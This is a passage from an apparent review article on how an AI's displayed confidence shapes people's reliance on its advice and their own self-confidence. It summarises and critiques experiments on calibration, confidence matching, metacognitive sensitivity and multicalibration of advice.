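These are ratios of odds, not percentages. A value of 1 means the bad choice was as common as the good one, and a value above 1 means it was more common. Suppose that in 100 cases, people reject a correction they needed 30 times and accept one 10 times. The odds are 30/70 and 10/90, so the ratio is about 3.9, although people rejected 30 of the 40 corrections, or 75%.

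In every group, people whose first answer was right usually kept it when the AI gave wrong advice. But when the AI gave right advice with low confidence, people whose first answer was wrong usually kept it too. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that these people may have sensed a mismatch between the AI's confidence and its answers. A simpler explanation is that people discount any advice labeled "low" confidence.

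The first two rows of the table add little to the rows for high and low confidence. Wrong suggestions always had low confidence in the matched group and high confidence in the mismatched group, so the automation bias for "mismatched" suggestions is the same as the automation bias for high confidence. Conservatism bias overlaps in the same way, apart from small differences in the calculation.

The puzzles may also have affected the results. Every participant saw the same suggestion and label on a given puzzle, so the researchers can't separate the effect of a label from that of the few puzzles that carried it. If the AI's answer was easy to check on some puzzles, accuracy on them would have been higher with any label. Automation bias was lower at medium confidence than at either low or high confidence, which hints at such differences between puzzles. If only the labels mattered, it should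 have fallen between the other two values.

Everyone also solved the puzzles in the same order. To avoid making people distrust the AI too early, the researchers put no wrong or mismatched suggestions among the first three, so people saw mismatches only after some experience with the AI. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order and items may have influenced the results, and recommend randomising the order. Having 184 participants doesn't solve this problem, because they all saw the same 15 combinations of puzzle and label.

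### Learning to reinterpret confidence

People can learn to correct for an AI's confidence if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then told them which colour an AI had picked as having the most dots and how confident it was. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Each person did this 50 times and earned one cent for every correct judgement.

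The AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns. In the standard pattern, the best strategy was to accept suggestions with confidence above 50% and reject the others. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident AI. In the fourth pattern, the researchers reversed the standard confidence, so the AI was usually right when its confidence was low and usually wrong when it was high.

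| Confidence pattern | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, people did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions at first, but only 19% in the last ten trials. People had more trouble when the AI's confidence was reversed, so that it was higher when the AI was wrong. They initially did worse than chance because they trusted high confidence, and 44% of them never learned to do much better than guessing, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

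Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's displayed confidence and *v* is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. With *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, they take the displayed number at face value. With *w* = 0, they ignore it, and with a negative *w* they read high confidence as a bad sign.

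After each trial, the model compares the outcome with what the person expected and adjusts both values in proportion to the error. If someone thinks a suggestion is 70% likely to be right and it turns out wrong, the error is 0.7. For the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate for baseline trust after a wrong suggestion was 0.46, so *b* falls by about 0.32.

Over the 50 trials, baseline trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity to its confidence rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. In the model, people at first took a displayed 60% to mean about a 70% chance of being right. By the end, they took it to mean about 32%. That was still too high, because under the distributions the researchers used, such suggestions were right only about 1% of the time.

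The model may also explain what went wrong with the warnings about the city-photograph AI. People in the dot experiment came to trust the overconfident AI less overall, but they paid more attention to differences in its confidence, so they could still recognise its good suggestions. The people who were warned seem to have lowered their trust without learning which suggestions were good.

However, the dot experiment made it unusually easy to learn to interpret the AI's confidence. Participants had to find a cut-off, and an ideal observer could have used confidence alone to judge with 97% accuracy whether the AI was right. Even the "standard" AI was far from calibrated, because it was right about 96% of the time when it displayed 60% confidence. People would need much more practice if confidence were only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

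When the AI's confidence was reversed, people had to abandon the assumption that high confidence is good. The model's estimate of their final sensitivity was −2.15 for those who succeeded and 0.01 for those who failed. Those who failed had learned to ignore the AI's confidence, but not to interpret it in reverse.

### Confident accusations

High confidence can also fail to persuade. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines at work were true. For each of ten accounts, participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), then gave their own on the same scale. One group was told that the AI was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that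 often.

The researchers had predicted that people would stay closer to the more accurate AI's ratings when it was more confident. Instead, people's ratings were further from the AI's when it was very confident that an account was a lie. When the AI judged an account to be a lie, its ratings averaged about −25, while people's averaged around −5, 19 points closer to "true". When it judged an account to be true, its ratings averaged roughly 25 and people's averaged 19 or 20, only about five points closer to "lie".

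The distance between a person's rating and the AI's is a poor measure of rejection, because it tends to grow with the AI's confidence even among people who follow the AI. Suppose someone always agrees with the AI but is half as sure. When the AI gives −10, they give −5, a distance of five points. When the AI gives −40, they give −20, a distance of 20 points. By this measure they rejected the more confident accusation more strongly, although it made them surer that the account was a lie. A distance that grows with confidence is therefore compatible with the result from the city photographs, where higher confidence made people adopt more advice.

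But the scale can't explain why people treated accusations differently, since it is the same on both sides. When Loconte and colleagues looked only at the size of the deviations, not their direction, they found that it grew with the AI's confidence for accusations but not significantly for verdicts of "true". People also stayed closer to the more accurate AI. This fits an earlier experiment summarised in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), in which the model's confidence in single predictions had little effect on people's trust, and its stated and observed accuracy had a larger one.

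Some participants probably reversed correct verdicts. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true account was rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would score 0.5. The 89% accurate AI scored 0.90, and the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. If they had softened its verdicts without reversing any, they should have scored at least 0.79, because the AI was right about both accounts in roughly 79% of such pairs. With the less accurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

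Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overrate their ability to spot lies, which earlier research puts at about chance level. Those who thought they did better than the AI also tended to deviate from it more (a correlation of 0.34). The second is that people normally assume others are honest and don't want to accuse someone falsely. This better explains why people resisted the AI's accusations more than its verdicts of "true", because people who just trusted their own judgement more should have resisted both.

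### Why the results differ

One reason is that people in the dot experiment gave no answer of their own and had no better information than the AI's confidence. Someone who has already recognised a bridge in San Francisco, or who finds an account of surgery convincing, has a reason to overrule a confident AI. A good explanation can also influence people's decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions together with AI, confidence did not strongly predict switching, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

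Mistakes also seem more serious in one task than in the other. Misjudging an AI's guess about coloured dots harms nobody, while calling an injured person a liar feels serious. But no one in the lie-detection experiment faced real consequences. Participants received £1.80 however well they did, and the instructions did not mention any punishment for the people who wrote the accounts. Loconte and colleagues think real consequences could make people even more reluctant to accept confident accusations. Li and colleagues expect people in medicine or the military to behave more cautiously than people looking at city photographs. Neither experiment tested these predictions.

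Whether people can correct for a miscalibrated AI probably depends most on the feedback they get. In the dot experiment, participants learned after every trial whether the AI was right, even if they had rejected its suggestion. Many workplaces provide much less feedback. If a bank rejects a loan applicant because its AI showed only 55% confidence that they would repay, it never finds out whether they would have. It does find out when borrowers default after the AI confidently predicted they would repay. Its staff could therefore learn in time to distrust an overconfident AI, but they would have few chances to discover that an underconfident one deserves more trust.

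## How AI confidence changes people's confidence in themselves

Seeing how sure an AI tends to be may affect how sure people feel about their own answers. The grid treats a person's self-confidence and the AI's confidence as separate inputs, which is accurate for the first question someone answers with an AI but may not be by the tenth. For example, a doctor who has worked for months with software that usually displays 95% confidence may become surer of diagnoses made without it.

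Psychologists first saw one partner's confidence change the other's in pairs of people. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which partners saw each other's confidence ratings and drifted towards a similar average, which researchers call confidence matching. It can begin almost at once, and the less confident partner usually moves further. Matching helps when two people are about equally good, because it keeps either from dominating just by habitually giving high ratings, but it helps less when their abilities differ. An AI is often much more accurate than the person using it, and its confidence doesn't adjust to theirs.

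### Three rounds of income predictions

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li and colleagues gave 270 people in the United States the same kind of income task that Ma and colleagues used. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, with new profiles in every round. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 profiles (80%) and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. People were right about 64% of the time without its help.

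The AI advised one third of the participants. For another third, software adopted the answer of whichever was more confident, the person or the AI. The rest watched the AI decide. Half of the people in each group learned after every profile whether the answers were right. Everyone gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it before seeing the AI's suggestion for that profile, so the AI could only influence these ratings through earlier profiles.

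Li and colleagues measured how far each person's average self-confidence was from 80.4% in each round. The table gives the change in this distance in standard deviations, and a negative number means that people moved closer to the AI:

| Compared with the first round | Everyone | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| While working with the AI | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.32 |
| After the AI was gone | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.18 (not significant) |

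The shift was modest. Among people who had the AI as an adviser, the distance averaged 7.9 points in the second round, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the spread was similar elsewhere, a change of 0.42 standard deviations is two or three points of confidence. The AI's role made no significant difference, so watching the AI seems to have been enough to cause the shift.

Feedback weakened the effect of the AI's confidence on people's self-confidence, probably because it repeatedly showed them that they were wrong about a third of the time. It is less clear whether feedback also made the effect wear off, because the self-confidence of people who received feedback did not differ significantly between the last round and either earlier round.

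When people had the AI as an adviser, their confidence in their final answers was much closer to the AI's, only 3.0 points away on average. That makes sense, because 88% of their final answers agreed with the AI. Someone who copies an answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of it, but would be mistaken to carry that confidence over to their own answers.

### Whether the AI's confidence caused the shift

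Li and colleagues assigned feedback and the AI's role at random, so they can say what those two things caused. They did not vary the AI's confidence, and nobody went through all three rounds without an AI. In the second round, 245 of the 270 people were less confident than the AI. Anything that made people surer over time would therefore have brought most of them closer to it, such as growing used to the task or getting a set of profiles that looked easier. (Accuracy did not change significantly between rounds, so the profiles were probably not much easier in fact.)

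Li and colleagues reply that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence can't explain. But people whose average confidence is unusually high in one round tend to have a less extreme average in the next, even if nothing has influenced them.

In the event-planning experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people's confidence in their own planning rose more when they had declined the AI's help than when they had asked for it. This suggests that simply having an AI around isn't what makes people feel more capable. However, people chose for themselves whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

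A better test would pair people at random with confident and hesitant partners. Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, did this with 27 people in two studies. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw a partner's answer and confidence. They believed the partner was a person in a nearby room, but a computer generated its answers. Participants were more confident in their own judgements when the partner was confident than when it was hesitant, but no more accurate. This is evidence that a partner's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves, although people who know the partner is a machine might respond less.

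Ma and colleagues randomised whether people saw an AI's confidence and found no significant effect on people's expected calibration error (ECE). That result is compatible with people's confidence aligning with the AI's. The AI's confidence averaged about 75%, which may have been close to how sure people already felt, and they judged only 20 profiles, so their confidence had little opportunity to change. ECE is also a poor measure of alignment, because moving towards the AI's confidence improves some people's calibration and worsens others'.

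People might also give higher confidence ratings without feeling any surer, and a rating inflated for show should not affect whether they take advice. To distinguish real from inflated confidence, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, sometimes let participants see more evidence before their final choice, because unsure people tend to want it. Each participant worked with two simulated partners, one underconfident and one overconfident.

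Without feedback, participants' confidence ratings moved towards their partner's, and how often they asked for more evidence changed to match. Their actual confidence seems to have changed, perhaps because they took the partner's confidence as a clue to how hard the task was. When there was feedback and the more confident answer counted for both partners, participants' ratings moved but their requests for evidence did not change. Participants there had a reason to raise their ratings, since an overconfident partner would otherwise always get their way.

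By this reasoning, the people in the income experiment who received no feedback probably did feel surer. But the evidence is inconsistent. Esmaily and colleagues also gave feedback and let the more confident answer win, yet their participants' pupils were wider when the partner was hesitant. Wider pupils can indicate real uncertainty, but also effort or arousal.

### Who becomes worse calibrated

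Alignment changes how sure people are but not how often they are right. Its effect on calibration therefore depends on where a person starts. Li and colleagues distinguish four types:

| Type | Self-confidence compared with own accuracy | Self-confidence compared with the AI's | People in the second round | Effect of moving towards the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Too high | Higher | 25 | Better calibration |
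| B | Too high | Lower | 201 | Worse calibration |
| C | Too low | Higher | 0 | Worse calibration |
| D | Too low | Lower | 44 | Better at first, then worse |

Someone who is right 64% of the time and 70% sure is type B. They are already overconfident, so moving towards the AI's 80% confidence takes them further from their accuracy. Someone who is right 68% of the time but only 60% sure is type D. Their calibration improves as their confidence rises to 68%, then declines, and above 76% it is worse than when they started. Type C requires accuracy above the AI's average confidence, which nobody in this experiment achieved.

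Most people were type B because the AI was much better at the task than they were. A well-calibrated AI that is right 80% of the time has to display about 80% confidence on average, which is far too much confidence for someone who is right 64% of the time.

To support this analysis, Li and colleagues report that among type B people of equal accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a higher ECE (the correlation between ECE and distance was −0.80). Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because when two equally accurate, overconfident people are both less confident than the AI, the more confident one is both more overconfident and closer to the AI. The correlation confirms the direction of the harm but doesn't show how much anyone's calibration worsened. If type B people's confidence rose by two or three percentage points, their ECE would have risen by roughly 0.02 or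 0.03.

The researchers also found that more accurate people were slightly more confident in the first round (correlation 0.17), but not significantly so in the second (0.06) or third (0.03). They take this as a sign that alignment disrupted calibration. With 270 people, a fall from 0.17 to 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

### A drift from 70% to 78%

Suppose a person is 60% sure of their answer on four questions in ten, 70% sure on another four and 90% sure on the other two, for an average of 70%. They get 55%, 65% and 80% of these groups right, respectively, or 64% overall. After using an AI for some time, they feel eight points more confident on every question. Their average confidence rises to 78% and their expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.06 to 0.14, while their accuracy stays the same.

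If "sure" means above 75%, this person was sure of 20% of their answers before the drift and is sure of 60% after it. Let the AI display 70% confidence on half the questions and 90% on the other half, and be perfectly calibrated, with errors unrelated to the person's. In 1,000 questions they disagree 416 times:

| Cell | Person | AI | Before the drift | After the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | 72 | 33 |
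| 2 | Unsure, right | Sure, wrong | 24 | 11 |
| 3 | Sure, right | Unsure, wrong | 24 | 63 |
| 4 | Sure, right | Sure, wrong | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | Sure, wrong | Unsure, right | 14 | 63 |
| 6 | Sure, wrong | Sure, right | 18 | 81 |
| 7 | Unsure, wrong | Unsure, right | 112 | 63 |
| 8 | Unsure, wrong | Sure, right | 144 | 81 |

Cells 5 and 6, where the person is sure of a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected, grow the most, from 32 cases to 144. Cells 3 and 4 also grow, from 32 to 84. The extra certainty is useful there because it helps people keep their right answers when the AI's advice is wrong. But these cases are fewer than those in cells 5 and 6 because the AI is right more often than it is wrong.

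Suppose the person switches to the AI's answer in three-quarters of disagreements when unsure and in half when sure. After the drift, the person switches in 61% of disagreements, about the same rate as people in the real adviser group. The person now gives up 75 right answers instead of 88, but keeps 108 wrong ones instead of 80. Correct final answers fall from 760 to 745, a loss of 1.5 percentage points. The average participant seems to have drifted much less than eight points, so the loss was probably smaller.

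Counting mismatched answers would suggest that the person has improved, even though their ECE has more than doubled. Over all 1,000 questions, mismatches fall from 520 to 400 because the person is now sure of so many right answers they used to be unsure about.

### Calibration and reliance

Li and colleagues also compared people's ECE in the second round with their mistakes. They define over-reliance as the share of all questions on which someone had the right answer but the final answer was the AI's wrong one. Under-reliance is the share on which the AI was right but the person's wrong answer became the final one. There were 90 people in each of these groups:

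| Correlation of ECE with | AI as adviser | Software picks the more confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Under-reliance | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Final accuracy | −0.22 | −0.43 |

When the AI was an adviser, worse-calibrated people followed its wrong suggestions less often. Li and colleagues explain that most of them were too sure of themselves and so kept more of their own answers, both right and wrong. The invented person above does the same after the drift. Poor calibration can therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In the earlier income study by Ma and colleagues, ECE rose with both kinds of error, but their measure of over-reliance is broader and includes people who were wrong from the start.

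These correlations don't show that poor calibration caused the errors, because the researchers did not assign people's ECE. Differences in accuracy could produce the same pattern, as in the earlier income study. Ann and Ben, for example, use advice in the same way, but Ann is right 80% of the time and Ben 60%, so Ben tends to have the higher ECE. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, Ann's under-reliance by these formulas is 11% and her over-reliance is 4.8%. Ben's under-reliance is higher, at 22%, because he has more wrong answers to keep, and his over-reliance is lower, at 3.6%, because he has fewer right answers to give up.

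The participants in this experiment differed less in ability than Ann and Ben do, but luck on the 40 profiles could have a similar effect.

The case for a causal link is stronger when software picks the answer given with more confidence, because the software uses people's confidence ratings directly. Too much confidence in a wrong answer, or too little in a right one, can then lead it to pick the wrong answer.

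### Learning caution from an AI

If people pick up an AI's level of certainty, a more cautious AI might make overconfident people better calibrated. The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested this and, unlike the income experiment, varied the AI's confidence at random. After the 100 images with feedback, the 300 novices were told that an AI was about 94% accurate. They then judged another 100 images and saw the AI's prediction after each judgement. Finally, they judged 180 images without feedback or an AI, and a better Brier score on these gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

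All participants saw predictions from the same model, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given how accurate the model was, because it had learned from people's probability judgements. Another group saw probabilities recalibrated to match the model's accuracy. These were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the images. The last group saw only the answer, "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

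| What people saw | Calibration error before the AI | Calibration error after the AI | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.206 | 0.159 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.208 | 0.216 |
| Answers only | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.214 | 0.215 |

(The calibration error here is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the cells were in fact cancerous. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in the ECE.)

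Only the cautious display improved people's own calibration. People who saw it were still overconfident afterwards, but much less so. The share of their judgements that were at least 90% certain fell from almost half to under 40%. The researchers fitted a curve relating stated probabilities to actual frequencies, and estimated from it that when these people said 90%, they were right about 65% of the time before seeing the AI and about 77% afterwards.

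They did not clearly get better at telling which of their answers to doubt. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group. By one measure, the cautious group's probability estimates got better at separating cancerous cells from healthy ones, but the improvement was not clearly larger than in the other groups.

A further, unplanned analysis replaced each probability people stated with how often the outcome actually occurred when they stated that probability. This removes any overall change in certainty. If people had learned which cells were hard, the corrected probabilities would have spread out more, with the easy cells nearer to 0% or 100%. They spread out only slightly, and no more in the groups that had seen probabilities than in the group that had not. Seeing the AI's probabilities had made people more cautious overall but had not taught them which cells were hard.

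### How the two results fit together

In the income experiment, the AI was more confident than most participants, who were already overconfident, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their accuracy. The novices in the blood-cell experiment were also overconfident, but the cautious AI gave them a lower confidence level to move towards, much as it would for a type A person. The effect on a person's calibration depends on whether the AI's displayed confidence and the person's accuracy are both above or both below the person's self-confidence, which the AI's own calibration doesn't determine.

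The group that saw the well-calibrated probabilities did not become surer, which is harder to explain. That AI gave extreme probabilities for over 80% of images and participants did so for about half, so simple alignment predicts that their confidence would rise. Seeing the right answers for 100 images may have prevented this, as feedback partly did in the income experiment. Participants had learned from the feedback that they were wrong three times in ten, which a cautious AI reinforced and a near-certain one contradicted. The bonus also penalized false certainty. If this explanation is right, an AI's confidence raises people's own mainly when they know little about their own record.

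Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident people a less confident AI, and showing users their own accuracy or that of similar people. The less confident AI would understate how likely it is to be right, a problem that telling users how often they are right avoids. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the accurate probability available and labelling any altered version as a teaching aid, because the display that teaches best may be wrong for the decision at hand.

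Both experiments tested people only within a single session of about half an hour to an hour. They don't show whether months of work with a confident AI would shift people's self-confidence more, or whether caution learned in the session would last until the next day.

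## Which confidence an AI should show

Designers can choose what confidence an AI displays, and calibration is only one possible goal. They could instead show a number that separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones as sharply as possible, or one that accounts for how sure the person already is. They could even show a false number if it led people to better final answers. Researchers have tested each of these ideas on people.

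### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Confidence can perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, which is called perfect metacognitive sensitivity, and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the extreme case of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one, so that anyone who knew this pattern could spot every mistake.

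*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes a more realistic model, which is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.16, yet its confidence is more useful than that of the model that always answered "cat", which had an ECE of zero.

Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor sensitivity. If an AI is right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, a designer can relabel those answers "70%". Relabelling generally doesn't change which answers the AI is more confident in, so it doesn't improve sensitivity. Improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training, as *Beyond Accuracy* points out.

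A common measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Another measure, *d*, is the difference between the average log-odds confidence of right and wrong answers, divided by the spread of log-odds confidence within each group. If log-odds confidence follows a bell curve in each group, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.64 and a *d* of 2 to an AUC of 0.92.

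### When a less accurate AI helps more

*Beyond Accuracy*, also by Li and Steyvers, includes a formula for how accurate a person can become by taking the AI's answer only above the switch point, the confidence at which the AI becomes more accurate than the person. Let *h* be the person's self-confidence, the same on every question, and *a* the AI's overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = h\,\bigl[a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + a\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]$$

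$$r = \frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{h}{1-h} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}\right) - \frac{d}{2}$$

Φ(*r*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *r*. Here it is the share of the AI's right suggestions that fall below the switch point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong suggestions that do. The first part of the formula covers questions on which people keep their own answer, and the second covers right suggestions that they accept.

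Suppose a person is always 70% sure and can work with either of two AIs. One is right 75% of the time but has a *d* of only 0.5. The other is right 70% of the time and has a *d* of 2. In 1,000 questions, the formula gives these results:

| | More accurate AI | More sensitive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 581 | 589 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 150 | 48 |
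| Own answers kept | 269 | 363 |
| Own answers kept that are right | 189 | 254 |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 84% |

The person accepts about the same number of right suggestions from each AI, but far fewer wrong ones from the more sensitive AI. Sensitivity matters less if the person knows very little, because they should then copy the AI almost every time.

The calculation assumes that the person is perfectly calibrated, knows how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence, and does equally well on questions where the AI is sure and where it is unsure. If the same questions are hard for both, the person might be right on only 60% of the answers they keep, and final accuracy with the more sensitive AI would be 81% instead of 84%. The example also works only for questions with more than two options. Below the switch point, the more sensitive AI is right only 31% of the time, and on a yes-or-no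 question it could do better by giving the opposite answer.

### Counting dots

To test the theory, the researchers asked 110 people to watch three-second animations of falling dots and pick the most common of four colours. One colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. Participants gave an initial answer and said how confident they were in it, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer and confidence. They learned the correct answer at the end of every trial.

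Each person completed 100 trials with one of five AIs. The last column of the table applies the formula to each group's initial accuracy, treating everyone in the group as equally sure on every trial:

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity (AUC) | People's initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Final accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
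| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, the more sensitive ones helped people significantly more. People who worked with the 55% accurate AI also did better than those who worked with a 66% accurate AI with an AUC of 0.89 or less. The 55% accurate AI was no better at the task than they were, but they could tell from its confidence when to use it.

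People in every group came within four points of the formula, which is impressive given that nobody told them how to use the AI's confidence. However, they could learn from the correct answer, which they saw after every trial, and an AUC of 0.99 made the AI's confidence easy to learn to use.

Language models are often much less sensitive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that several models reached an AUC of about 0.75 after training designed to improve their sensitivity. If the 70% accurate AI in the earlier example had that AUC, final accuracy would be 78%, only about a point higher than with the more accurate AI. Giving up accuracy for sensitivity is therefore worthwhile only if the gain in sensitivity is large or the loss of accuracy is small.

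A single AUC can also hide large differences between subject areas. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports results for 33 language models on 1,500 exam-style questions. One model had an overall AUC of 0.71, but its AUC was 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49, about chance, on natural science. A chemist couldn't use this model's confidence to tell which answers to doubt.

### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

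The dot-counting theory treats the person's accuracy as unrelated to the AI's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that when the two are related, even perfectly calibrated confidence can mislead a sensible person. In their work, confidence means the probability of a particular outcome, such as a treatment helping, so someone with 20% confidence is fairly sure that it won't help.

Their proof uses a small pattern of cases, which we can fill in with invented numbers. A doctor and an AI assess 600 patients, who fall into six groups of 100. The table shows how many patients in each group the treatment would help:

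| Doctor's confidence | AI displays 40% | AI displays 50% | AI displays 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | No patients | No patients |
| 50% | 20 | 80 | No patients |
| 60% | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the treatment would help 120 of the 300 patients for whom the AI displays 40% confidence, and 180 of the 300 for whom the doctor is 60% confident.

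Suppose the doctor should treat anyone with a better than even chance of benefiting. When the AI displays 50%, the doctor should treat patients if the doctor's own confidence is 50% but not if it is 60%. No sensible doctor would do this, because it means withholding treatment when they are more confident that it will help. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as confidence rises can make at most 420 right decisions, while someone who knew the table could make 480.

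Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition, human alignment, that rules out such reversals. If *Y* = 1 means that the treatment helps, *h* is the doctor's confidence and *b* is the AI's, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

If the doctor and the AI are both at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the treatment must help at least as often in the first group. The worst violation of this rule in the table is 60 percentage points (80% against 20%). If nothing violates the rule, at least one sensible way of deciding is also the best way. Otherwise, the most a sensible person can lose is proportional to the largest violation.

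Designers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. For the 300 patients about whom the doctor is 60% confident, the AI would display 80%, 20% and 80% instead of 40%, 50% and 80%. With the same correction for the other patients, the doctor could treat everyone for whom the AI displays 80% and make all 480 right decisions.

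This approach has practical drawbacks. Doctors have to enter their own confidence before they see the AI's, and two doctors may see different numbers for the same patient. Designers also need past cases with known outcomes for every level of confidence. Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence can move towards the AI's, so those cases may go out of date.

The researchers first looked for signs of the problem in 15,063 earlier judgements by 471 people about paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and incomes. People advised by the AI outperformed the AI alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. But these were four different tasks, so something else could explain the result. The researchers urged caution and called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

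### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran such an experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They rated their confidence that the card was red, saw the AI's confidence, and could then change their guess. They earned 12 pence for each right guess and lost 12 pence for each wrong one.

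The AI was calibrated by design. To use invented percentages, it might display 60% for two piles, one with 75% red cards and the other with 45%. To vary alignment, the researchers changed which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, they skewed the selection towards the AI's number, so people saw too few red cards from the 75% pile and too many from the 45% pile. Someone in this group could feel surer of red when red was less likely. A second group saw cards skewed away from the AI's number, and a third saw an unbiased selection.

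A fourth group saw the same kind of skewed cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had used data from another 302 people to recalibrate the AI for each of four levels of people's confidence. The four main groups had about 100 people each.

| Cards shown | Largest alignment violation | AI's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Skewed towards the AI's number, AI recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |
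| Skewed away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |

The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the pile's more common colour, whichever card came up. When people's initial guess was wrong, the two well-aligned groups ended up right at least 15 percentage points more often than the poorly aligned group. When the initial guess was right, the well-aligned groups did one or two points worse. Better calibration can't explain the larger difference, since the AI's expected calibration error (ECE) was higher in the two groups that did better.

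But the way the researchers skewed the cards could explain much of it. For the pile with 45% red cards, the AI displays 60%, which wrongly favours red. People in the poorly aligned group see too many red cards, so they tend to make the same mistake, and the AI can't correct them. Skewing the cards away from the AI's number has the opposite effect. If the AI displays 30% for a pile with 45% red cards, people see too many red cards and may wrongly guess red, but the AI favours black and can correct them. People in the well-aligned groups may therefore have corrected more mistakes because the AI was right more often when they were wrong, even if they used its confidence no better. The researchers did find more disagreement between people and the AI in those groups.

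The recalibrated AI provides a fairer test because the cards came from the same skewed selection. It raised the share of right final guesses by about two percentage points, whether the initial guess was right or wrong, but the evidence for the gain after wrong guesses was weak. This is a small benefit for data from 302 extra people. But recalibration removed less than half of the largest violation, and the researchers expect a finer adjustment to help more.

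Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn to use. With four levels of self-confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence, there are 52 combinations, and without alignment a person might have to learn the best decision for each one. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, and act only when the AI's confidence is above the cut-off.

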